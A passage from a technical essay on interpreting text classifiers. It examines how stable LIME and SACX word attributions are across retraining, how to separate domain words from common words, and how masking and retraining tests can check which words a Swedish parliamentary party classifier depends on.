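A word's selection frequency is the share of rounds in which it is selected. Most candidates had a very low one. Before filtering, the ten highest-ranked words for Informational description included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald". Nine of the ten were selected in only one round each, and the tenth, "colin", in three. The first stable word was "abstract", which ranked 45th and was selected in 98 rounds. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

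They take this as a sign that the attributions are unstable. But averaging causes part of the problem. A word that occurs in only one validation text can get a very high average from it alone, as "herring" did under the average rule in the earlier example. Such words would crowd the top of the list even if every training run produced the same model. Removing rare words before ranking would show how much of the drop is due to retraining.

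For comparison, the researchers trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that gives each word a weight, on the same random splits. Its top 100 stable words for each class had a mean selection frequency of 92.16 percent, compared with 74.01 percent for SACX. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because a word counted as selected for the SVM if it was among the 1,000 with the highest weights for the class, but for SACX only if it was among the top 20 in a text.

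SACX found no stable word for the Spoken class. XLM-R's average F1 on this class was 26 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 points between rounds. Since SACX uses only correct predictions, a round in which the classifier recognises no spoken texts yields no words. If that happened in more than 30 rounds, no word could be selected in 70 percent of rounds, however consistent the others were. The empty list may reflect failed training more than inconsistent explanations. The SVM did produce a list for the class, which included "applause" and "interview".

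To judge whether the keywords are useful, Rönnqvist and colleagues defined three measures for the top 100 words of each class:

- **Intrinsic distinctiveness** is the share of a class's keywords that are on no other class's list.
- **Coverage** is the average share of a class's keywords that occur in a text that the classifier correctly assigned to that class.
- **Extrinsic distinctiveness** is (coverage − cross-coverage) / coverage, where cross-coverage is the average share of the keywords that occur in a text from outside the class.

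They compared SACX with the SVM and with TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but occur in few others. They also calculated what share of the keywords were function words.

| Percent | SACX | SVM | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| intrinsic distinctiveness | 82.57 | 91.43 | 29.86 |
| extrinsic distinctiveness | 44.27 | 39.94 | 43.92 |
| coverage | 10.08 | 10.53 | 10.37 |
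| function words | 12.34 | 15.71 | 15.68 |

A correctly classified text thus contains about ten of the 100 SACX keywords for its class, and a text from outside the class contains between five and six. SACX is roughly as good as the SVM on these measures, but the researchers had used the same measures to help choose SACX's settings. The classifier's predictions determine which texts count towards coverage, but none of the measures tests whether those predictions depend on the keywords. A list could therefore score well on all three and still leave out words that XLM-R relies on.

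Rönnqvist and colleagues see SACX's lower share of function words as an advantage, since corpus linguists generally prefer keywords that reflect a text's content. A lower share is not in itself an advantage for someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on. Keeping only 20 words per text removes many small contributions, which alone could lower the share. The figures also depend on how function words are defined. Rönnqvist and colleagues include adverbs such as "also", unlike Saynova and colleagues.

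Some function words pass the filter. "To" ranked sixth for How-to and was selected in 96 rounds. Since nearly every English text contains "to", its presence can't identify the class, so the classifier must use the word's frequency, position or context, as in "how to".

### Are common words less stable?

None of these studies directly compared the stability of presence signals and frequency signals, so what follows is inference. Within a single speech, frequency signals should be less stable because each common word contributes little, so a small change in the model can alter its rank. Words like "we" and "our" also provide overlapping evidence, so a model can reach the same accuracy by relying mostly on either one, and which one may depend on the random seed. Loncour and colleagues found that explanations were least consistent when no single word in the text settled the label, which fits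 this view, although they tested the absence of a word rather than its rate.

Across a whole class, however, common words could have steadier scores than domain words. "Also" occurs in thousands of speeches, so its average score depends little on which ones end up in the sample. The average for a domain word that occurs in 20 speeches depends on the sample far more. Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar*, found a similar pattern. They trained an SVM on 100 different splits of web texts in 26 registers, and its performance was more stable when its features included grammatical information. They measured the stability of classification, though, not of attribution scores.

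The analyst can test this directly by correlating the training runs separately for common words and domain words, first within speeches and then for the class totals. Whether a word stays on the list after retraining does not show whether it is a domain word or a frequency signal.

### What a selection filter removes

Suppose ten common words give overlapping evidence for the Moderates, and the model trained in each round relies on a different five of them. Each word is then selected in about half of the rounds, so a threshold of 70 percent removes all ten, even though every model relied on the group, perhaps to the same extent. To detect such shared evidence, the analyst can add up the signed scores of all the common words in each round and report the mean and spread of the total.

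*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a related pattern in sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal values into separate features. Some of these features don't reappear when training starts from another seed, and more training reduces their share but doesn't eliminate it. As the title indicates, the spaces that groups of features span can still be reproducible.

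The filter can also remove rare words that the classifier uses in every round. In SACX, a third of the texts go into validation. A word that occurs in five texts of a class is missing from the validation set in (2/3)⁵ = 13 percent of rounds, so it can be selected in at most about 87 percent. If the classifier recognises only half of the texts in that class, each text has a 1/6 chance of providing a score, and the limit falls to 1 − (5/6)⁵ = 60 percent. The word would then normally fail the threshold even if it had the highest score in every text it appeared in. Dividing the number of rounds in which a word is selected by the number in which it could have been selected corrects for this.

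Selection frequency favors common words, because SACX appears to count a word as selected in a round if it reaches the top 20 of at least one text. If "also" has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in any one text but occurs in 1,000 correctly classified texts, it will be selected in over 99 percent of rounds. A high selection frequency for a common word is therefore weak evidence that the word matters in most texts.

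### Why a stable list can still be wrong

Repeating the training removes only the errors that vary between runs. If LIME exaggerates the effect of "also" because it compares each speech with one that lacks the word, it will do so for every retrained model.

In the experiment with "John", the explanations spread relevance across words that had no bearing on the class, even though a correlation of 0.7 might pass for reasonably stable.

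Quirks of the data also recur. When each training set is a random two thirds of the texts, any two sets share about two thirds of their texts, so a word typical of one talkative member will stay on the list through 100 random splits, and only a split by speaker will expose it. In SACX, "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday" were among the top 15 words for Opinion, each selected in at least 97 rounds. In the French study, weekday names were typical of news instead. The two studies used different languages and class definitions, but the contrast suggests that the weekdays reflect how publishers date their texts more than how people express opinions.

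Selection frequency, even at 100%, applies only to one way of training. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of SACX, applied to the same web texts. In that version, "newswire" and "reddit" were selected for Narrative in all 100 rounds and had the two highest scores. Neither is in the top 15 of the 2022 list, although their old scores would have put them first and second. The two versions differed in classifier performance and probably in their training settings.

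Stable lists can still contain real information. Bogaert and colleagues made one by keeping words that ranked in the top 100 by average relevance in at least five of ten models. They derived nine new features for a simple logistic regression from patterns in the list, such as verbs of quotation and words like "in short". The regression's accuracy on articles from another news outlet rose from 76.8 to 80.6 percent, a significant improvement. The best CamemBERT model reached 90.5 percent on the same articles, so the simple model still lacked much of what CamemBERT used.

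### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on how close the words are to the threshold. If a word has a fixed probability of being selected in each round, the binomial distribution gives its chance of passing a threshold of 70 percent:

| Probability of selection per round | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.1% | under 0.01% |
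| 0.9 | 98.7% | 99.95% | practically 100% |

Ten rounds are enough to remove words like "lollies" but are less reliable for borderline words. With 1,000 candidates that have a probability of 0.3, about 11 unstable words would still end up on the list. A threshold of five rounds out of ten, as in the French study, would let through 15 percent of such candidates. About 30 rounds is a reasonable compromise for a published list. More are useful if the conclusion depends on words near the threshold.

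Running 30 rounds is feasible for the Swedish classifier. Saynova and colleagues trained BERT for 6,000 steps of 48 speeches each. At the speed that Bogaert and colleagues report for CamemBERT on one graphics card, training one model would take about two and a half hours, and training 30 would take about three days. Explaining 2,000 speeches with relevance propagation would add about four hours across all 30 models. LIME would add more than two weeks, at the earlier estimate of 14 hours per model.

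Freezing the pretrained network and retraining only the final layer takes much less computation, but it underestimates the variation. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert kept the seven most relevant words from each of 100 explanations of one text. Only ten different words appeared when the network was frozen, compared with most of the text's 51 words under full training. Saving several versions of the model from a single training run should have the same drawback, since the versions share a seed and most of their training.

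Sometimes the analyst has only one model, for example because a company supplies it without the training data. The analyst can still measure how LIME's random deletions and the choice of texts affect the list, but not how the training seed affects it. The list should be presented as a description of that model, without conclusions about the classes themselves. If the training data are available, the analyst can train a few similar models to see whether the list is unusual.

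Agreement with other models doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to use that particular classifier. A word that only one model in 100 relies on is noise in a description of Social Democrats, but it affects decisions if that model is the one in use. Rönnqvist and colleagues call such attributions noise, but Integrated Gradients always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so some of the differences between runs may be real differences between models. Repeating the training doesn't show which differences are real and which are errors of the attribution method. The analyst has to test this by changing words in the texts and checking whether the model's predictions change.

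## Separating domain words from common words in the list

A word list that remains stable when the classifier is retrained can still mix domain words like "tax cuts" with common words like "to". To separate them, the analyst needs a sorter, a rule that labels each word as domain or common, or places it on a scale between the two. Sorters use different information, so one may rank a word at the top while another ranks it in the middle or at the bottom.

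### Stop lists and parts of speech

The simplest method is a fixed stop list. The analyst takes a published list of very frequent words, marks every word on it as common and treats the rest as domain words. Anyone can repeat the procedure, but a general list omits the stop words of a particular domain, such as "talman" in parliament, and some ordinary words with no connection to politics, such as "beautiful", so the method treats both as domain words. It also marks a stop word as common when the word matters for the task, as "her" did in the Senate debates on abortion.

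Gerlach, Shi and Amaral (2019) report in *A universal information theoretic approach to the identification of stopwords* that experts disagree on which words to put on a stop list. They give the example of a leading researcher on topic models, programs that group a collection's words into subjects, who removed 50 standard stop words in one paper, kept a vocabulary of 4,253 words in another, and used the 1,539 terms that occurred in more than five documents in a third.

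Instead of a list, the analyst can use a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, and treat the nouns, verbs and adjectives as candidates for domain words. This works for new compounds that no list contains, but it sorts words by grammar, not by subject. "Talman" is a noun and "beautiful" is an adjective, so both become candidates. "Also" is an adverb, so whether it counts as common depends on how the analyst classifies adverbs.

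Some words belong to several parts of speech. The Swedish "för" can mean "for", "because" or "too", and is also a verb form. A tagger can label each use separately, but LIME by default gives all uses of a word in a speech a single score, which the analyst can't divide between them. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, avoided this ambiguity in Czech by discarding every word form with more than one possible part of speech. That is harder to justify in a class explanation, since the discarded words may be part of the evidence.

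### How widely and how evenly a word is spread

Document frequency, the share of texts that contain a word, adapts to the collection. If the analyst calls a word common when it appears in more than, say, 20 percent of speeches, "talman" will probably fall into the right group. However, "beautiful" is rare in parliament without being a domain word, and "tax" may appear in most speeches if the collection consists of budget debates. Document frequency also does not count repetition within a speech.

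Measures of dispersion take repetition into account. Words tied to a subject tend to cluster in a few texts, while "the" is everywhere. Gerlach and colleagues measure this in four steps:

1. For a word *w*, calculate the share of its occurrences that fall in each text *d*: *p*(*d*|*w*) = *n*(*w*, *d*)/*n*(*w*).
2. Calculate the entropy of these shares, *H*(*w*) = −Σ *p*(*d*|*w*) log₂ *p*(*d*|*w*), in bits. It is zero if one text contains all the occurrences and log₂ *D* if they are spread evenly over *D* texts.
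3. Shuffle all the words of the collection across the texts, keeping the length of each text and the total count of each word, and calculate the entropy again. Repeat this many times and take the average, *H*̃(*w*).
4. Subtract: *I*(*w*) = *H*̃(*w*) − *H*(*w*). A value near zero means that the word is spread as evenly as chance would spread it, which makes it a stop word.

The shuffling is necessary because rare words can't have a high entropy. A word that occurs eight times has an entropy of at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a word spread evenly over 2,000 speeches would have about 11. A fixed cut-off for *H* would therefore make every rare word look concentrated. In a collection of newsgroup posts, "cancer" was much more concentrated than expected by chance, "the" was close to chance, and "thanks" was spread more evenly than expected by chance. Differences of more than 0.1 bits were statistically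 significant at every word frequency.

The method works poorly on rare words for another reason. In the same posts, 77 percent of the distinct words occurred fewer than ten times, and their information content *I* was typically close to zero, so many rare domain words would count as stop words. This matters less for the method's original purpose of reducing the data for topic models. The topics became more accurate and more reproducible even when Gerlach and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of the text. Removing stop words did not make a linear classifier trained on the reduced texts more accurate, but it lost little accuracy as long as they removed less than about 60 percent.

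Information content also does not use class labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 speeches per class, a common word averages ten occurrences in class A and eight in class B, and a rare word averages 0.05 and 0.005. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the common word has an information content of about 0.009 bits and the rare word about 0.018. Both are stop words by this measure, although both are useful evidence.

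If everyone who used the rare word had instead used it five times, its 55 occurrences would fall in 11 speeches and its information content would rise to 2.3 bits. So the measure finds words that cluster in particular speeches, which is a reasonable way to recognise subject matter on a finished list. Using it to choose which words the classifier sees would remove evidence of both kinds.

### Two ways to sort the Swedish lists

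Saynova and colleagues built a sorter into their method for producing the class explanation. The method works as follows:

1. Run LIME on each of the 2,000 speeches kept for explanation, and take the ten highest-scoring words.
2. Put each word on the list for the Moderates or the Social Democrats, depending on the sign of its score. A word that favours different parties in different speeches goes on both lists.
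3. Drop words that appear in two or fewer speeches.
4. Sort each list by one of two scores, average attribution or position in a word embedding.
5. Extract passages that contain the highest-ranked words, so that a reader can see them in context.

Their written algorithm skips speeches that the classifier mislabelled, but they describe the results as coming from all 2,000 speeches. There were 2,043 top-ten words for the Moderates and 2,085 for the Social Democrats. After the third step, 1,456 and 1,334 remained.

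The average attribution of a word is

*h*(*w*) = (1/*m*) × Σ score(*w*, *d*)

where the sum runs over all explained speeches and *m* is the number of times the word occurs in them. Speeches in which the word does not reach the top ten add nothing to the sum, but its occurrences there still count towards *m*. A word like "also" therefore needs a large total to get a high score.

The other score ignores LIME after the lists have been made. Saynova and colleagues looked up each word in a set of embeddings trained on general Swedish text, in which every word has one fixed vector. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the vectors of each party's list. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, called the first principal component. With *v*(*w*) for the vector of a word, *v̄* for the average vector of the list and *u* for that direction, the score is

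*h*(*w*) = *u* · (*v*(*w*) − *v̄*)

The idea is that political terms appear in distinctive contexts, so their vectors should be close together and away from those of everyday words. Saynova and colleagues expect this to work when texts have a specialised vocabulary, as in much of social science, but less well for purely grammatical tasks.

| Score | Moderates | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| average attribution, top five | "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation", "benefits dependency", "of peace", "able to work" | "the deliberation", "moderate-led", "kd" (the Christian Democrats), "the tax cuts", "the bourgeois" (parties of the right) |
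| average attribution, bottom three | "as" and two forms of "one" | "have", "of", "for" |
| embedding, top five | "expenditure area", "the budget bill", "employment tax credit", "unemployment insurance", "tax increases" | "the budget bill", "labour market policy", "samlingspartiet" (the Moderates), "youth unemployment", "tax cuts" |
| embedding, bottom three | "high quality", "beautiful", "classic" | "together", "u", "lady" |

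The top-ranked words are mostly political under both scores, but the two top-five lists for each party share no words, unless "tax cuts" and "the tax cuts" count as the same word. The embedding tends to rank words about budgets and employment highly, while average attribution tends to rank words that one side uses about the other, such as "left-wing government" and "moderate-led". Some of these are party references that remained after the speeches were cleaned.

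The two rankings differ even more at the bottom. The lowest words by average attribution are function words, while the lowest Moderate words by embedding are meaningful adjectives, such as "beautiful", that have little to do with politics. Treating these adjectives as the classifier's frequency signals would wrongly suggest that it counts how often they occur.

Average attribution also produces errors. The word it ranks highest for the Social Democrats, "the deliberation", looks more like parliamentary procedure than policy, although Saynova and colleagues expected the score to push down the domain's stop words. "Of peace" is also surprising among the strongest evidence for the Moderates. An average over a few occurrences can easily be high by chance, and the filter keeps words that appear in only three speeches.

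A word that is evidence for both parties causes another problem. "The budget bill" is among the top two words by embedding on both lists, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that the parties mention it in different contexts. If the sum in the formula includes scores of both signs, as written, such a word's positive and negative scores partly cancel, so it can rank low by average attribution even if the classifier uses it in hundreds of speeches. Averaging the positive and negative scores separately would prevent this.

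### What the first component of an embedding measures

The first component in PCA is the direction with the most variation, which doesn't necessarily separate domain words from common ones. Research on embeddings suggests that this direction often reflects word frequency. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the top two components of several widely used sets of embeddings reflect word frequency to a significant degree. They recommend removing the top components, about three for 300-dimensional vectors. This raised scores on word similarity tests by 2.3 percent on average, which suggests that those components contribute little to meaning.

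The frequency pattern might still reflect a real feature of language, for example if frequent words have more similar meanings. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested this by training embeddings on English Wikipedia and on a copy with all the words in random order, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. The top two components followed frequency in both cases, and more clearly in the shuffled copy, so the pattern comes from how the embeddings are trained.

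Word frequency can distort measurements that seem to be about meaning. Valentini and colleagues measured whether words were closer to "she" or "he", then removed sentences containing "he" and retrained the embeddings. With one type of embedding, "war" and "battle" eventually scored as more female than "hostess". Saynova likewise found that pre-training and term frequency affect the results of such embeddings on political text.

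Frequency information can help sort a word list. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) defends the top components because frequency helps to tell stop words from content words. Switching to a newer model wouldn't avoid this frequency information, since *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) describes the same pattern in the top two components of BERT. But if the first component measures only frequency, the analyst could count the words instead, which is easier to explain.

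The Swedish lists don't fit a pure frequency scale. "As" and "one" are far more frequent than "beautiful" and "classic", so they would be at the very bottom on such a scale. PCA on the 1,456 words LIME selected can also give a different first component from PCA on a whole vocabulary. A scale from politics to everyday description seems more likely, with function words somewhere in between. An analyst can check this by correlating the scores with log word frequency and looking at where the function words fall.

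Other embeddings would give other scales. Musil compared several sets of Czech embeddings. In those from a translation model, the first component separated verbs from nouns. In word2vec embeddings, which are trained to predict neighbouring words, parts of speech showed up only in the third to fifth components. In those from a classifier of film reviews, the first component ran from negative words to positive ones. Embeddings from the party classifier itself could therefore produce a scale from one party to the other instead of from domain words to common ones.

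The sign of a component is also arbitrary. When Musil trained the same translation model three times, the structure stayed the same, but the first component pointed the other way in one run. The analyst therefore has to look at the words to see which end is political. Because Saynova and colleagues ran PCA separately for each party, the same word can also have a different score on each list. A single PCA on both lists would make the scores comparable. A word missing from the embeddings has no score, and rare political compounds are the most likely to be missing.

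### Comparison with SP-LIME

Saynova and colleagues also ran SP-LIME, which selects example texts instead of sorting words, on the same classifier. They took the 20 speeches it ranked most representative, 11 by Moderates and nine by Social Democrats. The first explanation was the one with "NATO membership" among eight common words. The second had "protectionist" and "Minister of Trade", but also "and", "thanks", "wish" and two forms of "the".

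Further down the list, the explanations became more political. The twelfth included "middle income earner", "deregulations", "tax cuts" and "the housing market", and the sixteenth included "long-term unemployed", "the cleavages" and "sick". Even these explanations contained words like "and", "is" and "the". Saynova and colleagues conclude that SP-LIME overemphasises stop words because it searches for words that cover as many speeches as possible.

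Both methods start from LIME scores for the same model, so their results differ because of selection and sorting. SP-LIME's mixed explanations may give a better impression of the evidence in a typical speech, but they are less useful to a political scientist, who has to pick out the policy terms by hand. Capitalization adds to the clutter because "vi" and "Vi" (both "we") take up two of the ten places in the first explanation. Merging them before running LIME would combine their effects and free a place for another word.

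### Are explanations with domain words more often right?

To compare speeches, Saynova and colleagues also added up the embedding scores of the ten words in each speech's explanation. A positive sum means the explanation leans towards domain words.

| Explanation leans towards | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| domain words | 186 | 25 | 88.15% |
| common words | 1,413 | 376 | 78.98% |

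The difference is 9.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 14 if the speeches are independent. Speeches by the same member or from the same debate are not fully independent, so the true interval is probably wider. Saynova and colleagues take this difference as a sign that policy-related patterns may be more robust than habits of speech, but they note that the group with domain words is small.

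The comparison can't show that domain words make the classifier more accurate, because the two groups of speeches probably differ in other ways:

- **Topic.** The parties disagree openly on taxes and employment, so speeches on these subjects may be easier to classify whichever words the model uses.
- **Length.** A long speech usually repeats its common words more often. LIME deletes all the repetitions at once, which makes those words more likely to reach the top ten. BERT also reads only the first 512 tokens, so long speeches may be harder for it.
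- **Speaker.** A few spokespeople may give many of the speeches on budgets. If their other speeches were in the training set, the classifier could recognise their habits.
- **Leftover party names.** Words such as "samlingspartiet" score high on the political scale and give away the answer.

An analyst could compare speeches of similar length from the same debate, leave out those that refer to parties, and use only speakers absent from the training data. If the difference remained, it would be much better evidence that domain words are valuable.

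The sizes of the two groups also need careful interpretation, because they depend on where the zero point falls. PCA centres its scores, so they average zero over the distinct words on a list, each counted once. But common words appear in far more explanations than rare ones. If every domain word scored 1 and every common word −1, an explanation with four domain words and six common ones would sum to −2 and count as leaning towards common words. The 1,789 speeches on that side may therefore contain many domain words. Reporting accuracy across the whole range of sums would avoid the arbitrary cut at zero.

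The classifier did well in both groups, whatever the reason for the gap. It was right on 79 percent of the speeches whose explanations lean towards common words, far above the 50 percent expected by chance, and those speeches account for 88 percent of its correct predictions.

### When the sorter decides the result

A score that penalises common words will put domain words at the top of a list regardless of which words the model uses. Suppose a classifier relies only on the rate of "also". LIME gives the word a score of 0.05 in each of 1,000 speeches, where it occurs 8,000 times in total, so its average attribution per occurrence is 50/8,000 = 0.006. "Herring" has no effect on the classifier, but random error gives it a score of 0.01 in each of the three speeches that mention it once. Its average is therefore 0.01, which ranks it above "also".

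The embedding score is even less dependent on the model, because it uses no attribution scores once the lists exist. If the analyst took 1,456 words at random from the speeches, sorting them by this score would probably still put terms like "the budget bill" at one end. As a control, the analyst can sort several random lists of words that appear in about as many speeches as the real ones, then compare the top words of the random and real lists. If the top words of the random lists are just as political, political words at the top of the real list are no evidence that the classifier relies on policy.

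Saynova and colleagues may have meant the sorting to display both domain words and common words. LIME had already selected the words, and the sorting only arranges them so that a reader can find each kind. This is a fair defence of the complete list, from "unemployment insurance" down to "classic". But the sorting doesn't help a reader who sees only the first five words, and it doesn't show how much each end of the list contributes.

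The analyst can fix this by reporting each group's share of the total attribution:

share(*G*) = Σ |score(*w*, *d*)| for words in *G* / Σ |score(*w*, *d*)| for all words

with both sums running over all the speeches. Two classifiers could produce the same sorted list even though domain words make up 60 percent of the attribution in one and 15 percent in the other. Such a share requires scores for every word, not just the top ten in each speech.

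Absolute values also accumulate random error, as in the earlier example with "the". Adding the group's signed scores within each speech before taking the absolute value lets most of the errors cancel if they are independent. The result measures the group's net effect in each speech, so words with opposite effects cancel, as they do in the classifier's output.

The share also depends on the reference point of the attribution method. In the earlier example with ten uses of "also" and one of "unemployment", "also" receives 0.5 out of 1.5, or 33 percent, when the method deletes the whole word. When the method compares its count with a typical count of eight, "also" receives 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9 percent. Since LIME deletes words, its shares may overstate frequency signals. The share depends on the sorter too, because words like "beautiful" change groups. It would be best to calculate the shares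 with two sorters and put the words they group differently in a third group.

### Counting stop words as a fault

Some researchers build a preference for content words into their evaluation of explanation methods. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measure purity, the percentage of stop words and punctuation marks in an explanation. Despite the name, a lower value is better. They consider stop words incomprehensible to users and call explanations that contain them contaminated.

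The purity score has the same weakness as a score that penalises common words. If a classifier relies on the rate of "also", a method that correctly reports this gets a worse purity score than one that replaces "also" with "pension". The purity score also depends on the stop list. Vo and colleagues took theirs from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit whose English list includes "not" and "but", which can matter a great deal in a review.

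They also measured faithfulness, the percentage of texts that keep their label when the classifier receives only the explanation's ten words. They compared their own method, AIM, which trains one network to score words for every class at once, with LIME and three other methods. The results below are for a classifier that detects hateful or offensive posts on social media.

| Method | Stop words and punctuation (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
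|---|---|---|
| AIM | 19.78 | 92.98 |
| L2X | 21.87 | 75.32 |
| FI | 33.13 | 66.28 |
| VIBI | 33.91 | 67.25 |
| LIME | 37.73 | 80.56 |

LIME had the most stop words in all three datasets, so ranking the methods by purity would have put it last each time. Yet on one dataset it was more faithful than every method except AIM. On film reviews and news articles, it was more faithful than FI and VIBI but less faithful than L2X and AIM. AIM had the fewest stop words and the highest faithfulness in all three datasets, so few stop words and high faithfulness can go together.

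Purity makes more sense as a measure of readability. Vo and colleagues gave 30 students the ten key words for each of 50 film reviews and asked them to guess whether the review was positive or negative. With LIME's words, the students couldn't decide in 19 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for L2X and 8 percent for AIM. When they did decide, they were right 84 percent of the time with LIME, 83 percent with L2X and 90 percent with AIM. Stop words apparently made it harder to decide, which is a good reason to list them separately.

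Even the faithfulness test puts common words at a disadvantage. In a film review, "worst" can be enough to keep the label when nearly all the other words are removed. A speech cut to ten words can't preserve the difference between eight and ten uses of "also", so an explanation that correctly lists "also" may still fail the test.

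## Testing which words the classifier depends on

A sorted list like the Swedish one, with "the budget bill" at one end and "as" near the other, is a hypothesis about which words the classifier depends on. LIME gave the listed words high scores, but Saynova and colleagues leave measuring how faithfully those scores reflect what BERT computes to future work.

More attribution scores won't settle the question, because attribution methods can contradict each other, as they did in DocXEval. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which several methods were used to explain how a BERT classifier had labelled a film review that mentioned "Eastwood". A gradient method gave the name the highest score in the review, LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. Someone who suspected that the classifier associated certain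 names with good reviews couldn't tell from these scores whether they were right.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a positive score does not, in general, mean that increasing a feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not mean that changing the feature would leave the output the same. The proof covers methods that, like Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their scores. So a positive score for "also" doesn't guarantee that using the word more often would make a speech look more Moderate.

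To find out which words the classifier depends on, the analyst has to change the speeches or the training data and see how the labels change. The first test below takes the least work.

### Masking whole groups of words

The analyst replaces every common word in the test speeches with a placeholder and measures the trained classifier's accuracy, then does the same with the domain words. Unlike AOPC, which removes a short list of top words, this test removes an entire group, so it also captures small contributions from many words. At 200 speeches per second, one pass over the 12,019 Swedish test speeches takes a minute. The test needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it works even for a model on a company's servers.

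If half the words in a speech are common words and a tenth are domain words, masking the common words would probably hurt the classifier's performance more, even if it relied on all words equally. For each group, the analyst therefore also masks the same number of randomly chosen words as a control, repeats this several times and averages the results.

The accuracies in this table are invented. The classifier is right on 78 percent of unmasked speeches, and guessing would give 50 percent.

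| Common words masked | As many random words | Domain words masked | As many random words | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 71 | 77 | 77 | the classifier relies mostly on common words |
| 76 | 71 | 61 | 77 | it relies mostly on domain words |
| 75 | 71 | 76 | 77 | either group is enough, or neither matters |
| 57 | 57 | 70 | 77 | domain words matter, but the drop for common words may come from the sheer number of placeholders |

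When either group of words is enough for the classifier, masking only one doesn't show how much that group matters, just as occlusion gave "good", "not" and "bad" a score of zero in the toy review. Masking both groups at once solves this. If accuracy falls to about 50 percent, the classifier was relying on each group when the other was masked. If it stays near 75 percent, the evidence comes from other words, such as leftover party names.

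Unnatural text is a problem for this test, as it is when LIME deletes words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its label for "good", the analyst replaces the word with a placeholder and compares the outputs. But the training data contained no placeholder, so the output for it depends largely on the model's initial state and the random seed, which makes the score for "good" partly arbitrary.

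The result of such a test depends on how the analyst removes the words. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random from the inputs to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and compared five ways of removing them. Accuracy held up best when they used the mask token from BERT's pretraining or made the network ignore the removed positions. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model, and averaging over the possible fillings, often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

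One proposed remedy is to train the classifier on masked text from the start. Every training batch includes a second copy of each text, with the same label but with 50 to 95 percent of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal text by only 0.7 points on average. In a search for the words whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence, the reduction was up to 24 points smaller in models trained this way. Some of the damage attributed to missing words in removal tests may therefore come from the strangeness of the text, though these models may also have learned to rely on more words.

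Training on masked text produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a model already in use. It suits a project like the Swedish one, where the classifier is mainly used to describe the parties.

Masking a common word can also lower accuracy because the word's absence is itself evidence. In the earlier Poisson example, a speech without the common word has 2 nats of evidence for class B. A classifier that has learned this may assign nearly all masked speeches to B, which would reduce accuracy to about 50 percent even though the evidence from domain words is intact. The analyst should report how many speeches are assigned to each party and recalculate accuracy with the cut-off moved so that half go to each. Using one placeholder per word is also safer, because three in a row would reveal a long compound that BERT had split into three pieces.

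### Retraining on one group of words

In the second test, the analyst trains one new classifier on the common words alone and another on the domain words alone. Training BERT takes about two and a half hours per model at the speed estimated earlier, while a logistic regression on word counts takes far less time.

The results measure how much information each group of words contains, not which words the original classifier used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that relies on only one feature. If a model retrained on a second feature is equally accurate, the test wrongly suggests that the first feature was unimportant.

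In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT classifier to decide from a biography whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The dataset's creators had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, which made gendered words a strong clue. Wang and colleagues treated words like "she" and "his" as shortcuts and masked them in the training data, the test data or both.

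| Shortcut words masked in | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| neither | 97.46 |
| test data only | 94.84 |
| training data only | 92.66 |
| both | 97.34 |

Masking the gendered words only in the test data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so the original classifier probably used them, although random words were not masked for comparison. But a classifier trained and tested without the gendered words was almost as accurate as the original, because other words in the biographies provide nearly the same information. An analyst who had only retrained the model would therefore have concluded that the gendered words hardly mattered.

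Accuracy was lowest, with a drop of 4.8 points, when the classifier was trained on biographies without the words and tested on complete ones. Since the test biographies were missing no information, the drop most likely comes from unfamiliar input. It is larger than the drop from removing words the original classifier relied on.

A low score after retraining is more informative than a high one. If a classifier trained only on common words reaches 52 percent, and its training did not fail for some other reason, the original classifier can't be getting much from those words alone, though it could still use them in combination with domain words. If the new classifier reaches 74 percent, the original may or may not use the same evidence.

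Comparing the classifiers' labels speech by speech can help show whether the original classifier depends on common words or domain words. Suppose the original is right on 78 percent of speeches and the common-word classifier on 74 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 63 percent of speeches. Their real agreement will be higher because some speeches are hard for any model, so it is better to use a domain-word classifier of similar accuracy as the baseline. If the original shares many more mistakes with the common-word classifier than with the domain-word one, it has probably learned patterns similar to the common-word classifier's.

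### New speakers, periods and sources

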